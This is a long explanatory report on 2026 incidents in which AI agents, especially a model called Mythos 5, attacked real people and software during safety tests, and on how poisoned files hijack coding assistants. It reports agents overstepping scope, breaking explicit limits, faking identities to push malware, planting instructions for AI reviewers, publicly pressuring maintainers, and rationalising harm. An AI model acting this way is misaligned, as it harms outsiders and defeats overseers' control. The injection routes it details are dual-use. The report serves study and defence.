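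This uncertainty affects what the case shows. If a person built hackerbot-claw to attack open-source projects, the agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and the danger is that agents make such campaigns easy. By contrast, nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to attack real software.

### The matplotlib maintainer

In another case from early 2026, an AI agent offered a contribution to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer refused it, the agent publicly attacked the maintainer. The case involved pressure but no malicious code.

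The matplotlib agent's contribution was harmless, unlike the malware that Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer to accept. The matplotlib case is still relevant because maintainers' willingness to say no is one of the main protections open-source users have. If refusing an agent's code regularly leads to a public quarrel, some volunteers may start to accept changes they would otherwise examine more closely.

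Other maintainers have had similar experiences. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) summarises a study that searched online posts for reports of AI systems acting deceptively. From 183,420 posts that passed a first screening, the researchers identified 698 separate incidents, including agents publicly shaming maintainers for rejecting their pull requests. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over six months, though some of that increase may reflect more people using agents and posting about them.

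### How many incidents are there?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most careful public list, though it covers more than attacks on strangers. It contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

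METR collected the list for a study of AI agents used inside the leading AI companies. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives the study's conclusion that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small unauthorised operation of their own, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The 44 cases predate the July incidents.

The total is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Eighteen cases come from METR's tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and listed only the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published documents about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies supplied the remaining two anonymously. A company that publishes more about its failures will therefore appear more often, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't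 disclose.

METR's definition also leaves out some of the cases that matter most to outsiders, because it depends on whether an agent defied its user rather than whether it harmed a stranger. If hackerbot-claw's owner wanted it to attack other people's projects, its campaign would not belong on the list, even though it did more damage to open-source software than Mythos 5 did at AISI.

The table compares the cases in which agents tried to get code onto other people's systems or pressured someone who had refused it.

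| Case | Route | Target | Human direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Pull request, messages under false names, hidden text for coding assistants | Two developers and the users of myNetwork | Testers asked for an attack on a simulated network | Maintainer refused the code; known executions stayed inside containers |
| PyPI package, July 2026 | Public package | A fictional company's machines | Testers asked for an attack on a simulated company | 15 real systems ran it; agent entered one vendor's database |
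| hackerbot-claw, build systems, February 2026 | Pull requests that triggered automatic checks | Open-source projects, including Trivy | Unclear | Code ran in at least three projects; attacker took over Trivy's repository |
| hackerbot-claw, AI reviewer, February 2026 | Altered instruction file | Claude Code, reviewing for ambient-code | Unclear | Assistant refused twice |
| matplotlib, early 2026 | Public attack on a person | A maintainer who had refused a contribution | Unclear | Pressure only; no malicious code |

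## Why did the agents do it, and did they know the targets were real?

There are two main explanations, and both are partly right. The first is that the tests led to the attacks, because people told a model to hack something, gave it a route to the internet and sometimes left it with no permitted way to finish. The second is that the model was poorly aligned. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. The attacks on outsiders depended on mistakes in the tests, but in later experiments Mythos 5 often kept attacking even when it had clear information that its targets were real people.

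It is harder to say what the agents knew. Mythos 5 could recognise signs that it was on the real internet, yet it usually wrote that it was in a simulation. There is good evidence that it reached this conclusion through bad reasoning, but only weak evidence about whether it believed the conclusion.

### What the tests contributed

AISI ran the test with open internet access, no cyber classifiers and no rule against deceiving people, and Simon Willison found the result unsurprising under those conditions. The Record reports that AISI accepts its design choices enabled the incident "to some degree". The general instructions, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce in their analysis for AISI, also advised the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, but to try different methods. That advice is sensible for a hacking exercise, but it also gave an agent that could find no way into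 the simulated network a reason to look elsewhere.

The prompt error made this worse. Ten Mythos 5 runs received the faulty prompt, and in seven of them the agent tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody had told the agent that the rule was a mistake, and it broke this explicit limit to get to the flag.

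An impossible task can strongly affect what an agent does, as two of Anthropic's other incidents show. In one, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine.

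Anthropic's internal research model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic later replayed that run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When replays started from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented that incident, especially if the model had used it early.

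Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But this shows only that the incidents required an open connection. Mythos 5 stayed within AISI's limits in most of its runs, and some of the runs that went wrong had correct instructions. A badly written prompt can explain why an agent searches outside the network for a way in, but it doesn't explain well why an agent would invent a German engineer to vouch for malware.

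Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside AISI's own analysis, covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 affected outsiders, starting with an in-depth examination of the main run. That run was the worst, but the agent was also ready to deceive in others. In six of the other eight runs, XenoSpectrum reports, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. It also put up a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

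Anthropic rates the AISI incident about as serious as the PyPI case. The agent strayed somewhat less from its task in the AISI test, since it tried permitted methods first. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the false identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) did the same, reporting that the model had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". AISI was more careful about its own case. In August, it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according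 to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said it believed. It now blames two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

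To test for bias, Anthropic took the results the agent had received during the PyPI run, such as web pages and replies from servers, and showed them one at a time to copies of Mythos 5 that had none of the agent's history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the agent had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described most of the rest as part of the simulation and otherwise ignored the question. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during the attack, which depended on misreading it.

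Anthropic had falsely told the agent in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, an excuse that AISI's agent lacked. A reasonable agent might give such a statement a lot of weight at first. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the agent had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, even though the statement in the prompt had not changed and the agent had been collecting more signs that the internet was real.

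The answers also depended on details that should not have mattered. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

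### Changing the evidence and running the attack again

The model's answers to questions may not show why it acted, so Anthropic also tested whether it acted differently when the evidence changed. In this method, called resampling, researchers stop a recorded run at a chosen action, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If an edit changes the behaviour, the edited information probably influenced it.

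Some replays started at action 67, when the agent was about to commit to its PyPI plan. In some of these, Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, and in others it added signs of a fake one. The agent raised the possibility that the internet was real in about 88% of replays with the signs of a real system, compared with 11% without them. But it went outside its test environment in about 45% of replays whether the evidence pointed to a real internet, a fake one or neither. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation.

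When Anthropic inserted a blunter line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

A sincere belief in the simulation doesn't explain these results, because strong evidence against that belief should then have weakened the attack. Indifference to real harm doesn't explain them either, because the blunt statement should then have made no difference. The model seems to have been unwilling to carry out an attack it had to admit was real, but willing to go to great lengths to avoid admitting it. This interpretation goes a little beyond the data, because the blunt statement may have worked simply as an implied order to stop.

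Another experiment gives some support to that possibility. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning that the model tends to continue a course of action because it has already been following it. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, the October analyses similarly found that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

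Resampling also has weaknesses. The model starts from a record in which it has already misbehaved, which may make it more likely to continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model invents the results of each action, and a model also grades most of the outcomes. Comparisons between edits are more reliable than any single percentage.

The same experiments gave different results for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, wrote openly that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. Adding a registration record for a business several years old made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that the business existed. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut its rate of acting against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering.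 A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model had not considered who authorised the attack until Anthropic asked, and then it conceded every time that nobody had.

The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, but drew the wrong conclusion. It then recognised a real company's name and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the last stretch, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

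Anthropic's cases alone give at least three answers to whether the agents knew their targets were real. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but not that the attack was unauthorised. The research model investigated whether its target was real but got the answer wrong for a long time. Mythos 5 had the least excuse, since it never ran a systematic test and explained away most of what it found.

### What the agent answered and what it did

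AISI deliberately gave its agent real internet access, so it could examine the same model without the complication of a false assurance that there was none. Järviniemi and colleagues made use of compaction. A model can take in only so much text, so during a long run it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In the incident, the agent's summaries had called the two developers "personas", so a guess from early in the run later came back to the agent as an established fact.

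The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that one developer's account long predated the exercise, that both developers fell outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would have real consequences for real people. For each version, they let the model continue from that point for up to 50 turns, with another system simulating the results so that nothing reached the internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

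With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 replays. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of these replays ended with an attempt to harm someone, but the model's answers and actions still differed greatly.

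The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 replays and carried on in the other three. People normally give such orders in the prompt, and a model might take them less seriously in its own notes. The summary was also confusing, because it contained both an attack plan and an order not to attack, but stopping is the safer response to such a contradiction.

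AISI reports a gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models it compared. These include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

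One possible reason is that alignment training carries over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. A question about harm prompts the model to consider it, but an agent in the thirtieth hour of a hacking exercise has to think of harm unprompted, and often doesn't. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. AISI could not test the training explanation without knowing in detail how the companies train their models.

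When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave reasons. They identified 15 types of reason that were clearly invalid. The most common, in about nine out of ten answers, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target. But many human developers use Claude and keep such a file. In about a fifth of its answers, the model cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for words that fit that theme. Sometimes it argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This assumes that the attack was authorised, which was the point in question. The model also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was made up.

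Every one of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had merely been careless, it should also have made some mistakes that favoured the maintainer being real. It was capable of doing better, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it spent more turns on the attack, even though its results mostly suggested the maintainer was real. AISI concludes that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", which is much the same as what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. AISI thinks the motive was most likely to complete the task, but admits that this is difficult to analyse.

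The agent's lies show that it intended to mislead whoever was on the other side, but don't establish whether it thought that was a person. It faked an independent reviewer to deceive the maintainer, and it would have had the same reason to do so if it had taken the maintainer for an AI system playing a part.

### How often do other models do this?

Both organisations simulated the situation to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run or one model. Anthropic gave models hacking tasks that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted how often they took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and tracked how far the model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to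 deliver malicious code. The table gives the results for the most relevant models.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

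Mythos 5 has the highest rate in both columns. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have rates of roughly 30% in one column and almost zero in the other. Much of this difference is probably due to what each organisation counted. Anthropic included any of several harmful acts, while AISI counted only the last stage of a supply-chain attack. Anthropic's automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns that its rates are likely to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. None of these percentages estimates how often a model would attack somebody in ordinary use.

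A low rate can also have more than one cause. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave in its chain of thought was that it had met or expected practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 also gave this as its main reason, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it held back. A more capable model might get past those obstacles. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several others mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to expect restraint next time. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model filled its available memory before the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs.

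AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. That makes it hard to treat the problem as a defect of one Anthropic model, or to assume that newer models will always be better.

The behaviour also appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

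### Did training cause it?

Companies train these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. If a model sometimes earns that score by arguing its way around a rule, training could teach it to do so. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly hypothesise that training favoured models that reach a conclusion partly because acting on it helps them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it.

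Anthropic, which has the training records, found only limited support for this idea. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on, but the share fell to 2.0% by the end. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the share should have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes involved mock websites and applications, and some of the tasks were faulty and had no solution.

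Those faulty tasks closely resemble the July incidents. In both, the model had no legitimate way to finish and decided that nothing around it was real, which was correct only in training. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many training environments are simulations.

Anthropic also says it now regrets leaving a few early training tasks out of Mythos 5. The tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and there were some signs that the tasks made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

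Later experiments suggest the tasks would have helped. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the retrained copy about 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and contributed to the model's unusual behaviour, but it still hasn't identified a single root cause.

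### Are newer models better behaved, or better at spotting a test?

Anthropic and AISI agree that, in simulations, Anthropic's newer models attack outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 does. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

A model can suspect two different things during a test, with opposite effects on the result. If it suspects that the internet around it is fake, it may attack more freely because nobody would be hurt, and the test would overestimate the danger. It may also suspect that researchers are checking its conduct, a suspicion usually called evaluation awareness. In that case it may behave better than it would elsewhere, and the test would underestimate the danger.

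In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although the model identified the purpose in 45% of cases when AISI asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this possibility much more often. AISI's researchers read some of Opus 5.5's reasoning from the replays of the incident and thought it might have refused to attack partly because it suspected an alignment test.

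Newer measurements suggest that this problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from tools that examine the model's internal activity, so they can include suspicions the model never wrote down. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

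Anthropic also has evidence for its side. The retraining experiment compared copies of the same model that differed mainly in their later training, and the copy trained on more alignment tasks reasoned better. But Anthropic measured this in the kind of simulations that newer models are increasingly good at recognising, so the result does not fully answer AISI's objection.

Anthropic's replays of the real incidents are harder to dismiss, since the record up to the chosen moment came from real systems and the model had to take only one further step. In the replay of Mythos 5's PyPI run, Mythos 5 stopped at the key moment about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. Mythos 5.1 did nearly as well on the other two incidents. Opus 5 almost never stopped in the research model's run, where it did worse than Mythos 5. These uneven results suggest Opus 5 has not learned a general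 caution about real targets. Mythos 5.1 may have come closer, though a model can suspect a test during a replay too.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the published results can't show how much each contributes. AISI's doubt matters more to anyone deciding how far to trust a newer model, because a real developer's repository may not look like a test.

In 89% of AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of them. Perhaps it would have behaved better on the real internet, but its instructions ruled out the targets whether or not they were real. Mythos 5 has already shown what can happen when a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

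### How far is a chain of thought evidence of belief?

Almost everything investigators know about the agents' reasons comes from text the agents wrote. AISI acknowledges that it has no clear way to verify this text, but considers the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident.

The text is most useful as evidence of a plan, because investigators can compare a plan with what the agent did next, as they could with the delayed second comment in AISI's test. They can't check a statement such as "this is a simulated internet" this way, because the agent might have acted the same whatever it believed, and Anthropic's resampling suggests that it often would have.

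Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, so at least some of them can't have been honest reports of what it believed, though the contradictions don't show which. The model may also have had no settled belief to report, with each answer depending mostly on the question and the text before it. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

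Anthropic tried to get around the problem by examining the model's internal activity. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity at a given moment into a short text description. The agent referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions in the PyPI run. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool compares the internal activity with the activity that typically comes before a particular word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the agent was calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

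This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool's output is sometimes made up, and the second tool can only produce single words. Some of the descriptions may also just reflect what the model wrote. For example, the tool may report that the model is building a justification for continuing because the model is arguing for continuing in the text. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that the agent's statements did not fully match its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

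It is therefore unproven that Mythos 5 secretly knew its targets were real. The case that it should have known is much stronger, because copies of the same model recognised the evidence when they saw it without the history of the attack. Whether it should have known may matter more for judging the model's safety than whether it did, because an agent that sincerely talks itself into a false belief whenever the belief is useful can do as much damage as one that lies.

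During real use, too, models sometimes seem to think they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

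## How does a poisoned file take over a coding assistant?

When a coding assistant reads a poisoned file, it may turn the file's text into a tool call. If an approval rule lets the call through, the command runs with the developer's privileges. Some attacks don't need this text, because the assistant installs something under a name the attacker controls or because its own software has a bug. Companies can patch these bugs, and often have, but nobody has reported a complete fix for the four main demonstrations from 2026 that exploit the assistant's judgement.

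### From a file to a command

Suppose a developer wants to improve a small open-source program that prints concert programmes for choirs. Someone has added a sentence to the project's documentation telling coding assistants to write a greeting into a new file called greeting.txt before they start work. This instruction is harmless, but a harmful one would go through the same steps.

Downloading the repository puts the poisoned file on the developer's machine, but nothing has run yet. The sentence could also have arrived in a package, a pull request, a bug report or a web page. Liu and colleagues report that in the Windsurf code editor, even a file's name could carry an instruction, because the software added file names to the model's prompt. That flaw is listed as CVE-2025-36730 in a public catalogue of software flaws.

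The developer opens the project in a coding assistant and asks it to correct the page numbers. The assistant loads any instruction files automatically and reads other files that look relevant. The harness copies their contents into the model's input, so the sentence about the greeting appears alongside the request about page numbers.

If the model treats the sentence as one of the project's rules, it writes a tool call to create greeting.txt. Attackers make this more likely by describing the action in neutral terms, for example as a routine debugging step. The tool call includes the new file's name and contents, but not whether the idea came from the developer or the documentation.

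Now the harness applies its approval rules. It may ask the developer, allow the action because the developer has already allowed edits inside the project, or send it to a second model for review. A greeting in the project folder would probably get through in all three cases. Attackers look for harmful actions that the rules also allow. *Claude Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how injected text could make Claude Code leak access keys from the developer's machine by running commands that needed no approval. Anthropic fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-55284) in June 2025.

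Injected text can also change an assistant's approval settings. GitHub Copilot could write to its own settings folder by default, so a planted instruction could make it turn on automatic approval for all its later actions. Maloyan and Namiot explain that nobody had treated this setting as sensitive before researchers reported the flaw (CVE-2025-53773). Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025, and now only an explicit action by the user can turn the setting on.

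Finally, the operating system runs the command under the developer's account. It confirms that the developer may create files in that folder and creates greeting.txt. The assistant then corrects the page numbers, and its closing summary may not mention the new file. If the sentence had told the assistant to copy the developer's passwords, the same kind of check would have passed, because the developer is allowed to read those too.

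The harmful command can run after the session ends. Liu and colleagues turned off the assistant's direct access to the terminal and found that attacks could still work, because the assistant could write the command into the project's source code. The developer would then run it as part of ordinary work.

Attackers don't have to plan every step either. In one test, an assistant followed a planted instruction to find passwords for cloud services. It started searching the whole disk, then switched to the user's home folder because the full search was inefficient. Someone writing a conventional malicious program would have had to anticipate that problem.

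### Why the model can't reliably tell whose words it is reading

Before each step, the harness puts together one long text. It contains the manufacturer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the project's instruction file, the developer's request and whatever the assistant has read so far. Software then converts this text into tokens, each represented by a number, and the model calculates how likely every possible next token is:

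$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are all the tokens so far and $t_{n+1}$ is the next one. The request about page numbers might be tokens 5,001 to 5,012, and the sentence about the greeting might be tokens 9,300 to 9,325. Both affect the result, and the calculation has no separate input for who wrote them.

The harness marks where the user's message begins and where a file's contents begin, and a well-built harness stops strangers from forging these markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned from examples how much weight to give the text after each one. No fixed rule forces it to ignore instructions in a file. According to Maloyan and Namiot, training a model to put its user's instructions first reduces successful attacks but does not eliminate them.

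Even a small failure rate matters when many people open the same file. Suppose, for illustration, that training has reduced the chance that an assistant follows the sentence about the greeting to 2%. If 100 developers each open the project once, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one assistant writes the greeting is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A real attacker could also reword the sentence until it worked more often.

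Even if a coding assistant could always identify who wrote each sentence, it could not reject all instructions from strangers, because developers want it to follow some of them. A project's documentation, for example, explains how to install the program and run its tests. A developer who asks an assistant to get the project working is asking it to follow those instructions. The assistant therefore has to judge what each instruction will do and whether it serves the developer's purpose.

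Liu and colleagues trace prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. This explains the greeting well, since a greeting has nothing to do with page numbers, but it explains less about some newer demonstrations, in which the harmful step looked like part of the job.

### Instruction files taken as authority

An attacker who plants an instruction in an instruction file doesn't need to disguise it. Liu and colleagues tested such attacks with a system called AIShellJack. In each test, the system loaded a poisoned rules file into one of five real codebases, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and recorded which commands the assistant ran. They wrote 314 attack instructions and tried them on mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

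The assistants carried out many of these instructions. They created new user accounts, changed login settings, and scheduled tasks that would keep an attacker's access after the session ended. The project's programming language made little difference, and the attacks worked with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a defect in one model, although newer models may respond differently.

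Developers often download rules files that strangers have shared. A developer who would never run an unknown program might still open one of these files, because it looks like a page of coding conventions. Cursor 1.7 and earlier versions loaded a project's rules file automatically, which could let an attacker run commands if the settings were permissive (CVE-2025-61592).

### A clean repository with a set-up error

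In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026), Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated an attack in which the repository contained no payload. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in generative AI. They asked Claude Code to get an example project running that looked like an ordinary tool for putting software online.

Claude Code read the set-up notes, installed the required packages and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error message telling the user to initialise it first and giving the command. Many legitimate programs do this. Claude Code ran the command, which started a set-up script. The script fetched what looked like a configuration value from an internet record the attackers controlled, and ran it as a command.

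This gave the attackers an interactive connection to the test machine, with the same access as the developer's account. The developer's screen showed only two routine setup messages. Because the payload was stored elsewhere, an attacker could replace it at any time without changing the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht stress that every file in the project looks unremarkable and would pass review, but this is probably too strong. A script that downloads text and runs it as a command is a familiar warning sign, and an experienced reviewer who opened it might well have stopped there. The assistant, however, was trying to fix an error rather than review the project, and the error message included an obvious solution.

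The attack didn't depend on the assistant confusing a stranger's words with the user's, since a person in a hurry might have run the same command. The developer had asked for a working program, and the assistant followed the project's own directions to get it working. Hall and Engelbrecht show in their post that the attack can work, but they give no success rate.

### Documentation written for AI readers

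Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, sometimes with a longer version called llms-full.txt. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes these as conventions that help AI agents read a site's contents. An agent installing a company's software can look there for instructions.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 internet domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file pointed to a package or internet domain that nobody had registered.

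The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages under them that did nothing except contact the researchers' server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more machines then did the same, at other Fortune 500 companies and at start-ups.

Most or all of the machines that ran the malicious PyPI package of July 2026 belonged to security companies that test new packages. The same could have been true here, but the researchers' records of which programs started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. In this case the code ran on real corporate networks, but it was harmless by design, so no machine was compromised.

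In this case a real company wrote the instruction on its own website, presumably without bad intent, so the attacker doesn't have to write anything for the model to read. The agent correctly identifies the source and follows the instruction as intended. The installation is dangerous only because someone else now owns the name. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising them don't either.

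A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing in such a file. Researchers at NVIDIA found a related gap in Cursor. Its safeguards blocked a command injected directly through a GitHub issue, but when a pull request introduced a malicious Python package, Cursor installed it, and the payload ran during installation.

### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes hallucinate software packages, recommending names that don't exist. If many assistants invent the same name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install the package. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early test by Bar Lanyado, who asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which non-existent packages they recommended repeatedly. Lanyado published a harmless package under one of these names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.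 Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems, so AI probably misled fewer than 30,000 developers.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues extended the idea from packages to whole projects and called this version HalluSquatting. A project's GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name, but people usually remember only the project's name. If a developer asks an assistant to download a project by name, the assistant has to find the owner's name or guess it.

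The researchers asked six models for the download command for each of 15 popular projects, repeating each request 100 times per model. For five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models named the wrong address in 0.9% of answers. For ten projects from 2025, the error rate was 92.4%. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, the model never got the owner right. The most likely reason is that the older projects appeared in the training data and the newer ones did not.

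An attacker couldn't directly use most of the wrong answers, because the invented owner's name was already taken or was an obvious placeholder. But in 27% of answers about the recent projects, the name was free to register. Different companies' models also often produced the same invented name, so an attacker could target users of several assistants with a single registration.

Searching the web first made the greatest difference to whether the assistant got the address right. In one set of experiments with Cursor's command-line tool, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when it searched, and 99.1% were wrong when it did not. It skipped the search about a third of the time. Small changes in the wording of the request affected whether the assistant searched, and the effect varied by model. When the researchers simply asked it to download the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched,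 while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always did. When they asked for a command that would download the project, the pattern reversed.

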